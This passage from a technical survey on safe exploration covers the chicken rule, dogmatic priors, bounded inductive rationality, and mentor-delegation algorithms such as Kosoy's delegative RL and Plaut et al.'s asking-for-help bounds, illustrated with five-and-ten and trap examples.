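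This argument assumes that the agent could still evaluate a trial after deleting the rule. Demski questioned this assumption in the comments, using the chicken rule as an example. Without that rule to block vacuous proofs, it is unclear how a proof-searching agent could decide at all. The agent can see this and so has a reason to keep the rule. It never has to apply the rule, although it can't know that.

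Demski compares the choice to the transparent Newcomb problem, because what the agent would do if it saw a proof of its own action affects how well it can reason when it sees no such proof. Demski also finds it somewhat plausible that an agent could keep the chicken rule as a foundation but decide not to apply it in cases like Troll Bridge.

Demski suggests that the same considerations apply to forced exploration, but warns that the analogy may not hold. Most of what researchers know about agents that approve of their own design relies on Löb's theorem, which does not hold if we replace "provable" with "has a probability of at least 95%".

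A proof-search agent with sound axioms can keep its chicken rule without harm because the rule never fires. A logical-inductor agent's rule does fire, so if the agent correctly believes that 10 is fatal, keeping the rule will eventually kill it. If the agent deletes the rule, its estimate for 10 may become undefined, or a rich trader may control the estimate. Demski's reply therefore gives the agent a reason to keep the rule but does not make the rule safer.

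### Learning about traps from safer evidence

An agent that explores for expected value needs a reasonable estimate of t before its first trial. Diffractor argues that it can usually get one, because evidence about most traps can be found elsewhere. Modelling and small tests in uninhabited areas can show us that firing a full nuclear arsenal would be dangerous. A very powerful particle accelerator might trigger vacuum collapse, in which empty space changes to a different state and the change destroys everything it reaches. The physical laws that would make this possible presumably have effects we could test at lower energies.

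Diffractor also expects few false alarms. AIXI halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. Suppose we add to an ordinary theory of physics a law whose only effect is to make one action fatal. If the law takes 20 digits to state, the new theory gets about a millionth of the original's weight. To keep an agent from a harmless action, a false theory would have to overcome this penalty and match the true theory on every test except the action itself.

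The same penalty applies when the special law is real. An agent with no other evidence of the danger would give it a probability of about one in a million, and might take the fatal action. The penalty also helps only if the ordinary theory already predicts that the action is good. If predicting the benefit requires a special law of the same length, g and t are about equal, and the condition for a trial fails.

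Kosoy raised a more serious objection. An agent's prior includes simple hypotheses designed to predict well until a critical moment and then switch to manipulative predictions. Suppose such a hypothesis is two bits shorter than the true one. It starts with four times the weight, and Bayes' rule preserves this ratio as long as both predict the same observations. If these are the only two hypotheses left at the critical moment, the agent gives the manipulative one a probability of 80%. The agent then faces an irreversible choice, and it can't determine from past observations which hypothesis is true. Kosoy's solution is to let someone else make that decision.

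Kosoy also described a case where collecting the evidence is dangerous. Suppose controlled vacuum collapse is the only way to survive the heat death of the universe. To find out whether it would work, we would have to identify which of several possible kinds of vacuum we live in, and the necessary high-energy experiments might set off an uncontrolled collapse. As far as Kosoy knows, this is consistent with current physics. Someone with a probability for each kind of vacuum could still work out the best choice, even with no safe test available.

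### Priors that prevent exploration

The length of a description depends on the programming language. With a suitably chosen language, even Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is a legitimate simplicity prior, and it makes an agent nearly certain that any departure from a given policy leads to zero reward forever. Diffractor acknowledges that simplicity priors can fail this way and again suggests deferring to a human early on.

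We might try to rule out the dogmatic language by requiring a short translator between it and an ordinary one, but Leike and Hutter's calculations suggest that it could meet this requirement. Running ordinary programs in the dogmatic language takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra digits, which is seven for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the translator has to describe the ordinary language, the favoured policy and ε, which needn't take long if the policy is "always take 5". We would also have to choose the ordinary language. Leike and Hutter consider the dogmatic language unnatural but know of no successful definition of a natural one.

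The resulting agent can perform worse than chance. Suppose it earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the favoured policy gets only every third digit right. The agent sticks to that policy and averages 1/3 per digit, while random guessing would average 1/2. If it repeatedly chooses among slot machines, it can stay forever with any machine that pays something on average.

A prior can also remove the reason to explore without making the agent expect exploration to be harmful. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior applies to an agent with a horizon of m rounds. It combines every hypothesis with every string of m binary digits and gives the strings equal weight. On each round, the matching digit determines whether the environment swaps the agent's two actions. The digits are independent, so the result of one round doesn't help the agent choose in the next. Every policy therefore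 has the same expected value, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

Common standards of optimality don't exclude these agents. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. If another policy does better somewhere, we can find the first situation where the two choose differently and build an environment that rewards the original policy's choice forever and punishes the other's. Another standard is a policy's average value over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. With a suitable prior, a policy of doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as we like.

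Adding exploration can overcome a bad prior. The agent BayesExp explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal whichever language defines its prior. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Whether an untried action is worth the risk also depends on what the agent will do afterwards. AIXI assumes it will follow its plan. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues) defines an alternative, Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions and plans only the next one.

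*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a problem, suggested by Diffractor, that affects a related agent. The agent is on an island and wants to reach a better one. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. An agent that plans one action ahead jumps only if it believes it is more than 50% likely to swim afterwards. It would certainly swim, because it prefers 1 to 0. But if it believes the probability is 50% or less, it never jumps, so it never learns that it would swim. The spurious counterfactual here is the agent's false belief about its own behavior.

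An agent that planned the whole crossing would jump, but it could no longer account for the possibility of losing control of its actions. Wyeth gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear accident, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. A robot that always assumes it will follow its plan keeps going back into those rooms because it plans to behave properly there, whereas a robot that predicts its own actions can learn to stay out.

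Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent of this kind is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep following its decision rule. According to a later edit to the post, the theorem is currently broken because the proof doesn't account for the fact that the agent can underestimate actions it doesn't take.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers agents that plan k actions ahead and predict their own later actions. With k = 2, the swimmer plans to jump and then swim, so it no longer needs to trust itself to swim after jumping. If the crossing takes ten strokes and the agent could stop before any of them, it has to plan 11 actions ahead. The paper proves that as k grows without limit, the agents' behaviour approaches the best possible according to their beliefs, provided those beliefs meet certain conditions.

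Those beliefs can still be wrong about untaken actions. The paper defines them as the limit of a sequence of models that give every action a positive probability, as the unused actions' probabilities go to zero. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose that in the nth model the agent takes 10 with probability 1/n and gets 0 when it does. In the limit, the agent always takes 5 and believes that 10 gives 0. If we change the 0 to 1 in every model, the agent still always takes 5 in the limit, but believes that 10 gives 1. An agent that always takes 5 would never observe anything that contradicts either belief.

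The paper proves more generally that, for any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs agree with everything the agents observe and make those policies optimal. The value of information is often too weak to overcome a dogmatic belief in catastrophe, so the paper calls for more active exploration. It suggests adapting Thompson sampling but leaves the details to future work.

### Hypotheses that bid for trials

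In Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of bounded inductive rationality, the agent estimates the reward of the action it chooses and compares this estimate with the reward each hypothesis promises for the action it recommends. The theory doesn't use a prior over environments or define what reward an untaken action would have given.

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid using rewards for untaken actions, partly because comparisons with them can favour bad behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent takes action A with probability p. The reward for A is 0.25 + 0.5p, and the reward for the alternative is 0.25p higher. An agent that always takes A gets 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the alternative would have given it 1. An agent that never takes A gets only 0.25 but has no regret, so minimising regret also minimises reward.

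Their standard has two parts. The first is no overestimation: the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. The second is coverage, which limits when the agent may ignore a hypothesis. The agent rejects a hypothesis on a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it does this infinitely often, it must have evidence from a test set, a set of rounds on which it followed the hypothesis's recommendation. The record of the hypothesis is

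$$\sum_{\text{test rounds}} (\text{reward} - \text{promise}),$$

and this must fall without limit over the rounds on which the agent rejects it.

Promises make the tests fair even when the agent tests different policies on different rounds. Suppose each round offers several numbers and the agent receives the one it chooses, so the best policy is to choose the largest. If the agent tests this policy mainly on rounds where every number is below 0.5, and tests a worse policy on rounds with larger numbers, the worse policy earns more on average. But a hypothesis that recommends the largest number and promises exactly that number always earns what it promised. Its record is therefore zero on any set of rounds, and the agent can't keep rejecting it.

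Oesterheld and colleagues meet both requirements with an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent adopts the winning bid as its estimate, and the winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

Suppose two hypotheses start with no money and receive the same allowances as before, 1/(n·i²) for the ith hypothesis on round n. The first recommends 5 and promises 0.5, and the second recommends 10 and promises 1. Suppose also that 10 pays 0 but does no lasting harm, and that the first hypothesis wins ties. From round 2 on, the first can afford to bid 0.5, which it gets back whenever it wins. The second saves its allowance until round 5, when it has about 0.52 and wins the auction. The agent then takes 10 and gets nothing, and the second hypothesis has to start saving again.

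It wins again on rounds 34, 249 and 1,837. Each wait is about seven times longer than the one before, because the allowances shrink. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent makes four failed trials and loses 2 units of utility out of a possible 5,000. If 10 is a trap instead, the agent is ruined on round 5 with a total utility of 2.

The proof that the auction works relies on a limit on the bidders' losses. The agent's overestimates are losses for the winning bidders, who can pay for them only from earlier profits and allowances. The total overestimate therefore can't exceed the total allowance, and the average allowance per round tends to zero.

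For coverage, the agent rejects a hypothesis only when the hypothesis can't afford to bid its full promise, so its wealth is then below 1. Its wealth is at least its record plus all its allowances, so

$$\text{record} < 1 - \text{total allowances}.$$

Each hypothesis receives an unlimited total allowance over time. If the agent keeps rejecting it, its record must therefore fall without limit.

### Every identifiable action gets tested

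The coverage requirement forces the agent to take dangerous actions even without an auction. Suppose the agent has to cover every efficiently computable hypothesis, and an efficient program can pick out action a on each round. Then one of those hypotheses always recommends a and promises the highest possible reward, 1.

The agent rejects this hypothesis whenever its estimate is below 1. If that happens infinitely often, the hypothesis's record must fall without limit. Each test can lower the record by at most 1, so the agent must take action *a* infinitely often. In the altered five-and-ten problem, an agent that kept taking 5 would earn 0.5 per round, so it couldn't keep its estimates at 1 without overestimating. It therefore has to try 10 at some point, and the first trial is fatal.

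The agent can't restrict its trials to convenient rounds either. Another hypothesis recommends 10 and promises 1 on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and promises 0 on all the others, so tests on those other rounds can't lower its record. If the agent's estimate is below 1 on infinitely many of the power-of-2 rounds, it has to take 10 on infinitely many of them. The same applies to any infinite set of rounds that an efficient program can pick out, as it does for the decaying schedule in *density zero exploration*.

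An agent whose estimates reach 1 and stay there is exempt, because no hypothesis can give a higher estimate. Cohen and colleagues' theorem has a similar exception for environments where the agent's value approaches the maximum.

Limiting the hypotheses' computing power doesn't remove the danger. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the agent generally needs more computing power than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different action and promise 1, and the agent would never test it. But "take 10 and promise 1" is so simple that almost any limit on program size or running time would allow it.

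The theory allows any set of hypotheses, so we could leave out the dangerous ones by hand. If we remove every hypothesis that ever recommends 10 with a promise above 0.5, an agent that always takes 5 and estimates 0.5 meets the standard. Hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 for taking 5 fail whenever the agent tests them, and the remaining recommendations of 10 never promise more than the agent's estimate. This agent avoids the trap, but it also meets the standard in the original problem, where it keeps getting 0.5 and never learns that taking 10 gives a reward of 1. So whoever chooses the hypotheses must already know whether 10 is dangerous.

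Requiring a hypothesis to keep its promises on familiar actions before it can recommend an untried one would not reliably screen out harmful actions. Suppose a hypothesis recommends 5 and promises 0.5 for the first 1,000 rounds, then recommends 10 and promises 1. It has a perfect record when it first recommends 10, whether 10 is a better choice or a trap.

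## Can an agent ask instead of trying?

An agent that suspects a trap can delegate the decision to a mentor, which is a person or policy that chooses for it. If the mentor takes 10 and nothing bad happens, the agent learns that 10 is safe without trying it itself. If the agent asks many times and the mentor never takes 10, that is weaker evidence that 10 is unsafe.

*Musings on Exploration* recommends replacing exploration rules with delegation. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, explores by delegating, but it can still enter a trap when it acts on its own estimates. Guaranteeing the safety of the whole agent also requires limiting when it may act alone.

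### Learning from a sane mentor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a guarantee of this kind. The agent has a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the mentor behaves and an environment with finitely many states and actions, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. When the agent delegates, the mentor's action changes the environment as if the agent had taken it, and the agent observes both the action and the new state.

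The mentor must be what Kosoy calls ε-sane, which has two parts:

- The mentor never takes an action that lowers the best value achievable in the long run.
- In every state, the mentor has a probability above ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

The agent works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and adopts the best policy under that hypothesis.
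2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the mentor would never take the action under one of them, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs on what it observes and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

Suppose the agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses about the five-and-ten problem. Under the first, taking 10 is harmless and pays 1, and the mentor takes it 10% of the time. Under the second, taking 10 is fatal and the mentor never does it. Both hypotheses allow 5, so the agent can take 5 without asking. Whenever it draws the harmless hypothesis and wants to take 10, it has to delegate to the mentor.

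If 10 is harmless, the mentor takes it after ten requests on average. That rules out the fatal hypothesis, and the agent takes 10 from then on. If 10 is fatal, the mentor always answers with 5. With η at 0.01, the agent discards the harmless hypothesis after 44 such answers and never takes 10. A mentor who sometimes takes 10 has about a 1% chance of avoiding it 44 times in a row, in which case the agent would wrongly settle for 5.

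Without the threshold, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep the agent asking. But with it, the agent might discard a true warning in problems with noisier evidence. The chance that it ever discards the true hypothesis is at most about η(N − 1).

The agent delegates only when its remaining hypotheses leave it unsure which actions the mentor would take, so it expects to learn at least a minimum amount each time. It has only a finite amount to learn, which limits how often it delegates.

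Let γ be the discount factor, so that roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds matter. Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1 and proves that it shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For a million rounds, these factors are about 0.03 and 32. But the regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. For ten hypotheses, this factor is about 32, which brings the product to about 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the product to 0.01 would take about 10¹⁴ rounds, even ignoring the remaining factors.

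The agent can outperform its mentor. In the example, a mentor who takes 10 only 10% of the time averages 0.55 per round, but the agent gets 1 once it knows that 10 is safe. Kosoy's earlier *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* required more of the mentor. Only the mentor knew the rewards, and its most likely action had to be optimal. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* weakened this requirement by letting the agent observe the rewards.

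Even sanity is a demanding condition for a mentor. Suppose that each day a fault in a power station goes unrepaired, it has a small chance of causing a permanent disaster. Any delay lowers long-run value, so a sane mentor has to choose the best response immediately. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019), the models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions, but Kosoy thinks they capture some of the most essential features of the problem.

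### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

In a model with a finite number of states, an agent could eventually ask about every state. Outside such models, an agent may never see exactly the same situation twice, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to new cases. Plaut and colleagues studied this problem in work on avoiding catastrophe in online learning.

On each round t, the agent sees an input x_t and either acts or asks the mentor, whose policy is fixed. As in their measure of total risk, the payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) of action y_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Regret is the product of the mentor's payoffs on the same inputs minus the product of the agent's:

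$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where π^m is the mentor's policy. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality we can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

To connect one input with another, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

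The left side is the change in risk if the agent faces x but copies what the mentor did at x′. If L is 1 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, copying adds at most one percentage point of risk. The agent doesn't have to know L, but it must measure how far a new input is from the ones it has asked about.

### Why similarity is not enough

Local generalization alone doesn't make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of times an agent asks its mentor for help grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the agent's worst-case expected regret tends to 1. This means that in the worst case the agent almost certainly fails to survive in an environment where the mentor is certain to survive.

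Their construction draws inputs uniformly between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the edges but becomes riskier towards the middle, as steeply as L allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, learning which one is safe throughout one section doesn't help predict which is safe throughout the next.

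Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes 100 requests in a million rounds. We use 10,000 sections, so at least 9,900 never get a request. In those sections the agent can only guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. A wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over about 495,000 wrong guesses, the risks add up to roughly 12.4, so the agent has about a 1 in 240,000 chance of surviving.

The number of sections has to lie between the number of requests and the number of rounds. If an agent can make 100 requests over a million rounds, 100 sections would let it ask once in each and learn every answer. With a million sections, each mistake would carry at most a one-in-two-million chance of catastrophe, so even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least 61%. Plaut and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two numbers, which is 10,000 in this example.

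### An algorithm that asks

The construction works because the mentor's policy can become more complicated as the number of rounds grows. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. For example, policies that take 10 above some cutoff and 5 below it have a VC dimension of 1, because they can assign either action to a single input but can't assign 10 to the lower of two inputs and 5 to the higher.

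For classes with finite VC dimension, the inputs also must not concentrate in tiny regions. Classes that meet the stricter requirement of finite Littlestone dimension don't need this condition, but the cutoff policies have infinite Littlestone dimension.

The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class. It asks the mentor on randomly chosen rounds and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. On the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and considers the action that policy recommends.

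The second part checks whether the agent has asked about a similar input before and seen the mentor choose the action it is considering. If the nearest such input is too far away, the agent asks; otherwise it acts. This check limits the harm each mistake can do, while the weights limit how many mistakes there are.

For one-dimensional inputs, the regret is at most proportional to T^(−1/3) log T, and the number of requests grows roughly as T^(5/6). If we ignore constants and logarithms and set L to 1, then over a million rounds the agent asks at random 10% of the time and treats an input as familiar if it lies within 0.0001 of a suitable earlier one. It makes about 100,000 requests and about 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the agent's total risk is at most about one percentage point higher than the mentor's.

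| Dimensions of the input | Rounds | Added risk of catastrophe | Share of rounds with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 billion | 0.1% | 3% |
| 2 | 1 million | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 1 million | 52% | 72% |

These figures show how the bounds scale and don't predict actual performance. Including the logarithm would alone raise the first risk from 1% to about 14%. The last row shows how quickly the guarantee weakens when an input has many features, because the agent then needs far more examples to have one nearby.

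The mentor also adds its own risk. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error per round has a 63% chance of making one within a million rounds, and an agent that matched this mentor would have no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

### Sudden dangers

Local generalization also requires danger to increase gradually. Suppose 10 is safe when a barometer reads above 0.5 and fatal when it reads below. The mentor takes 10 above 0.5 and 5 below. An agent that sees a reading of 0.499 and copies what the mentor did at 0.501 dies, although the readings are only 0.002 apart. L would have to be at least 500 for local generalization to hold here, and readings closer to 0.5 would require an even larger L, so no finite L works.

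A different description of the inputs can sometimes solve this. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray. If the cancer risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description would treat the two spots as very different. The agent only needs a distance measure that reflects this difference, but whoever supplies the measure has to know roughly where the danger begins. If every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, even learning a simple class of policies isn't enough, because the agent can't make a single mistake.

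### When actions change what comes next

In the model above, we compare the agent and mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so we ignore rewards the agent loses by ending up in worse situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., journal version 2026) removes this limitation. In its model, the agent's actions determine its next state, some states may be traps, there may be infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

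The main result is that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of rounds on which it asks tends to zero. The proof has three steps:

1. Take an ordinary learner that sees the mentor's choice on every round, and convert it into one that sees only the answers to random requests.
2. Add the familiarity check, which makes the total added risk of catastrophe tend to zero.
3. Show that any algorithm with this safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

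The third step works because the agent never uses the payoffs, so the guarantee holds for every definition of danger that satisfies local generalization. We can therefore define danger to include drifting into states the mentor would be less likely to reach. Suppose the guarantee limits each such danger to δ over the whole run. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so worse states reduce the agent's reward by at most δ per round, or Tδ in total. Choosing worse actions in those states adds at most δ to this loss.

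With one-dimensional states, regret and the number of requests grow roughly as T^(3/4). Leaving out constants and logarithms again, an agent with a million rounds loses about 32,000 of a possible million units of reward and asks its mentor for help about 32,000 times. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it is only guaranteed to approach its mentor's performance, not to exceed it. It also needs an exact measure of distance, full knowledge of its current state and a known class of mentor policies. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

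### Doing nothing when nobody can help

An agent without a mentor might still have a safe way to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025; appeared at a 2026 conference) studies an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It is positive for a fully familiar input and changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

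An agent that abstains learns nothing about the reward it would have received by acting. Suppose L is 1 and the input in each of 1,000 rounds is 1,000 units from the familiar one. If the policy's reward is always 1, abstaining in every round forgoes a total reward of 1,000. If the reward falls by 1 for each unit of distance, acting once loses 999. The agent can't tell these cases apart while it abstains, and Liaw and Plaut proved that no algorithm can guarantee a shrinking average loss in such settings.

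Liaw and Plaut's algorithm stays within a distance of ln T from the familiar input and abstains beyond it. Within that distance, it tries the policy in each small region until it has enough evidence that the policy does harm there. Over a million rounds, the distance limit is about 14, so if L is 1, a single trial loses at most about 14 units. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average loss tends to zero. The algorithm still learns by trial, which is tolerable because the loss from each trial is limited. The loss from an action that ruins every later round has no such limit, and they leave inescapable traps to future work.

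### Replacing exploration with requests

None of these theorems covers logical inductors, but we can test delegation on the five-and-ten problem. Suppose a logical-inductor agent follows the sentence rule with ε = 0.01, but asks a mentor on the rounds when it would have explored. The mentor knows the result of taking 10, and contracts on "utility given 10" settle when either the agent or the mentor takes it.

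In the original problem, the mentor takes 10. The rich trader therefore loses its money, as it does under forced exploration, and the agent learns to take 10.

In the altered problem, where 10 is fatal, the mentor always takes 5. Contracts on 10 therefore lapse, so a rich trader can hold the price of "utility given 10" at any level without losing money. If that price is 1, the agent takes 10 the first time it acts on its own estimates, and dies. Asking removes the forced trials but doesn't stop the agent from deliberately making a fatal choice. The mentor's refusals are evidence against 10, but they can't correct the price because the contracts lapse whenever nobody takes 10.

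The market could instead price "the mentor takes 10 if asked". This contract settles on every request, so traders can't hold a false price forever without losing money. The agent could then take 10 only when the price is above, say, 5%. But a logical inductor can post any prices on a finite number of days, and a single early error could be fatal. A safer rule lets the agent take only actions it has already seen the mentor take. If every round is the same, this makes the agent as safe as its mentor.

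When rounds differ, the agent again has to decide which ones are similar. A logical-inductor agent may face decisions described by programs, and changing one character in a program can reverse its result, so no obvious measure of distance would make local generalization hold. Kosoy's method works without such a measure, but it requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, which a logical inductor doesn't have.

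Delegation removes one conflict, between exploring indefinitely and avoiding catastrophe. If the agent has to take the fatal action itself, an exploration schedule whose probabilities sum to infinity makes a catastrophe certain. The agent can send infinitely many requests to a perfectly safe mentor without this risk. But if the mentor has a fixed chance of making a fatal error on each request, however small, a catastrophe is again certain in the long run.

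### What the mentor can't show

The mentor must already know which actions are safe. In the hidden-bit problem, a careful mentor who doesn't know whether 10 is fatal takes 5 every time. The agent copies this caution, and if 10 is the better choice, it gets half the utility it could have had. Kosoy's guarantee doesn't apply in that case, because the mentor never takes the optimal action. The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues can still hold, because it compares the agent only with the mentor.

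We could relax Kosoy's conditions so that they depend on the mentor's beliefs instead of the truth. The agent would then do as well as possible as judged by the mentor's beliefs, which is the best the mentor could hope for when building it. It would also inherit the mentor's false beliefs about untried actions.

Even a mentor with perfect knowledge doesn't reveal the value of the actions they avoid. A mentor who always takes 5 behaves the same way whether taking 10 would yield 0.4 or kill the agent. The agent doesn't need to know which is true while 5 yields 0.5. But if the value of 5 drops to 0.1, the agent should switch to 10 only if 10 would yield 0.4. It has to ask again, because its record contains no estimate of what 10 would do.

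The mentor's actions can also mislead the agent about what would happen if it took the same actions. In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent usually takes 5 and the mentor takes 10 on a few requests that the market can't predict. Those rounds yield slightly more utility, just as rounds with forced 10s did, so the agent switches to 10 and loses most of its utility. If the mentor always took 5, an agent that copied them would keep taking 5 and do well, but it wouldn't learn what switching to 10 would do.

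Kosoy's model assumes that an action has the same effect whether the mentor or the agent takes it. Without this assumption, the agent faces a further problem, because the mentor's results could mislead it. Suppose a self-driving car hands control to a human at a busy junction. The human edges forward and other drivers give way, because they expect a human to keep going. If they know that the car always brakes, they might not give way when it tries the same thing. The car would then be wrong to infer from the human's success that edging forward works for it too.

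Delegating to a mentor can help if the environment punishes exploration but not requests. If the troll in Troll Bridge ignores crossings that the mentor chooses, the agent can see that the bridge holds and then cross deliberately. A troll that also punished the mentor's crossings would mislead the agent as before.

We could try to keep the mentor's results separate by making contracts settle only when the agent itself chooses the action. The contracts would then measure what the agent needs to know. But if the agent never chose 10, the contracts on 10 would never settle, even when the mentor chose it, and the rich trader could again hold the price of "utility given 10" near zero without losing money.
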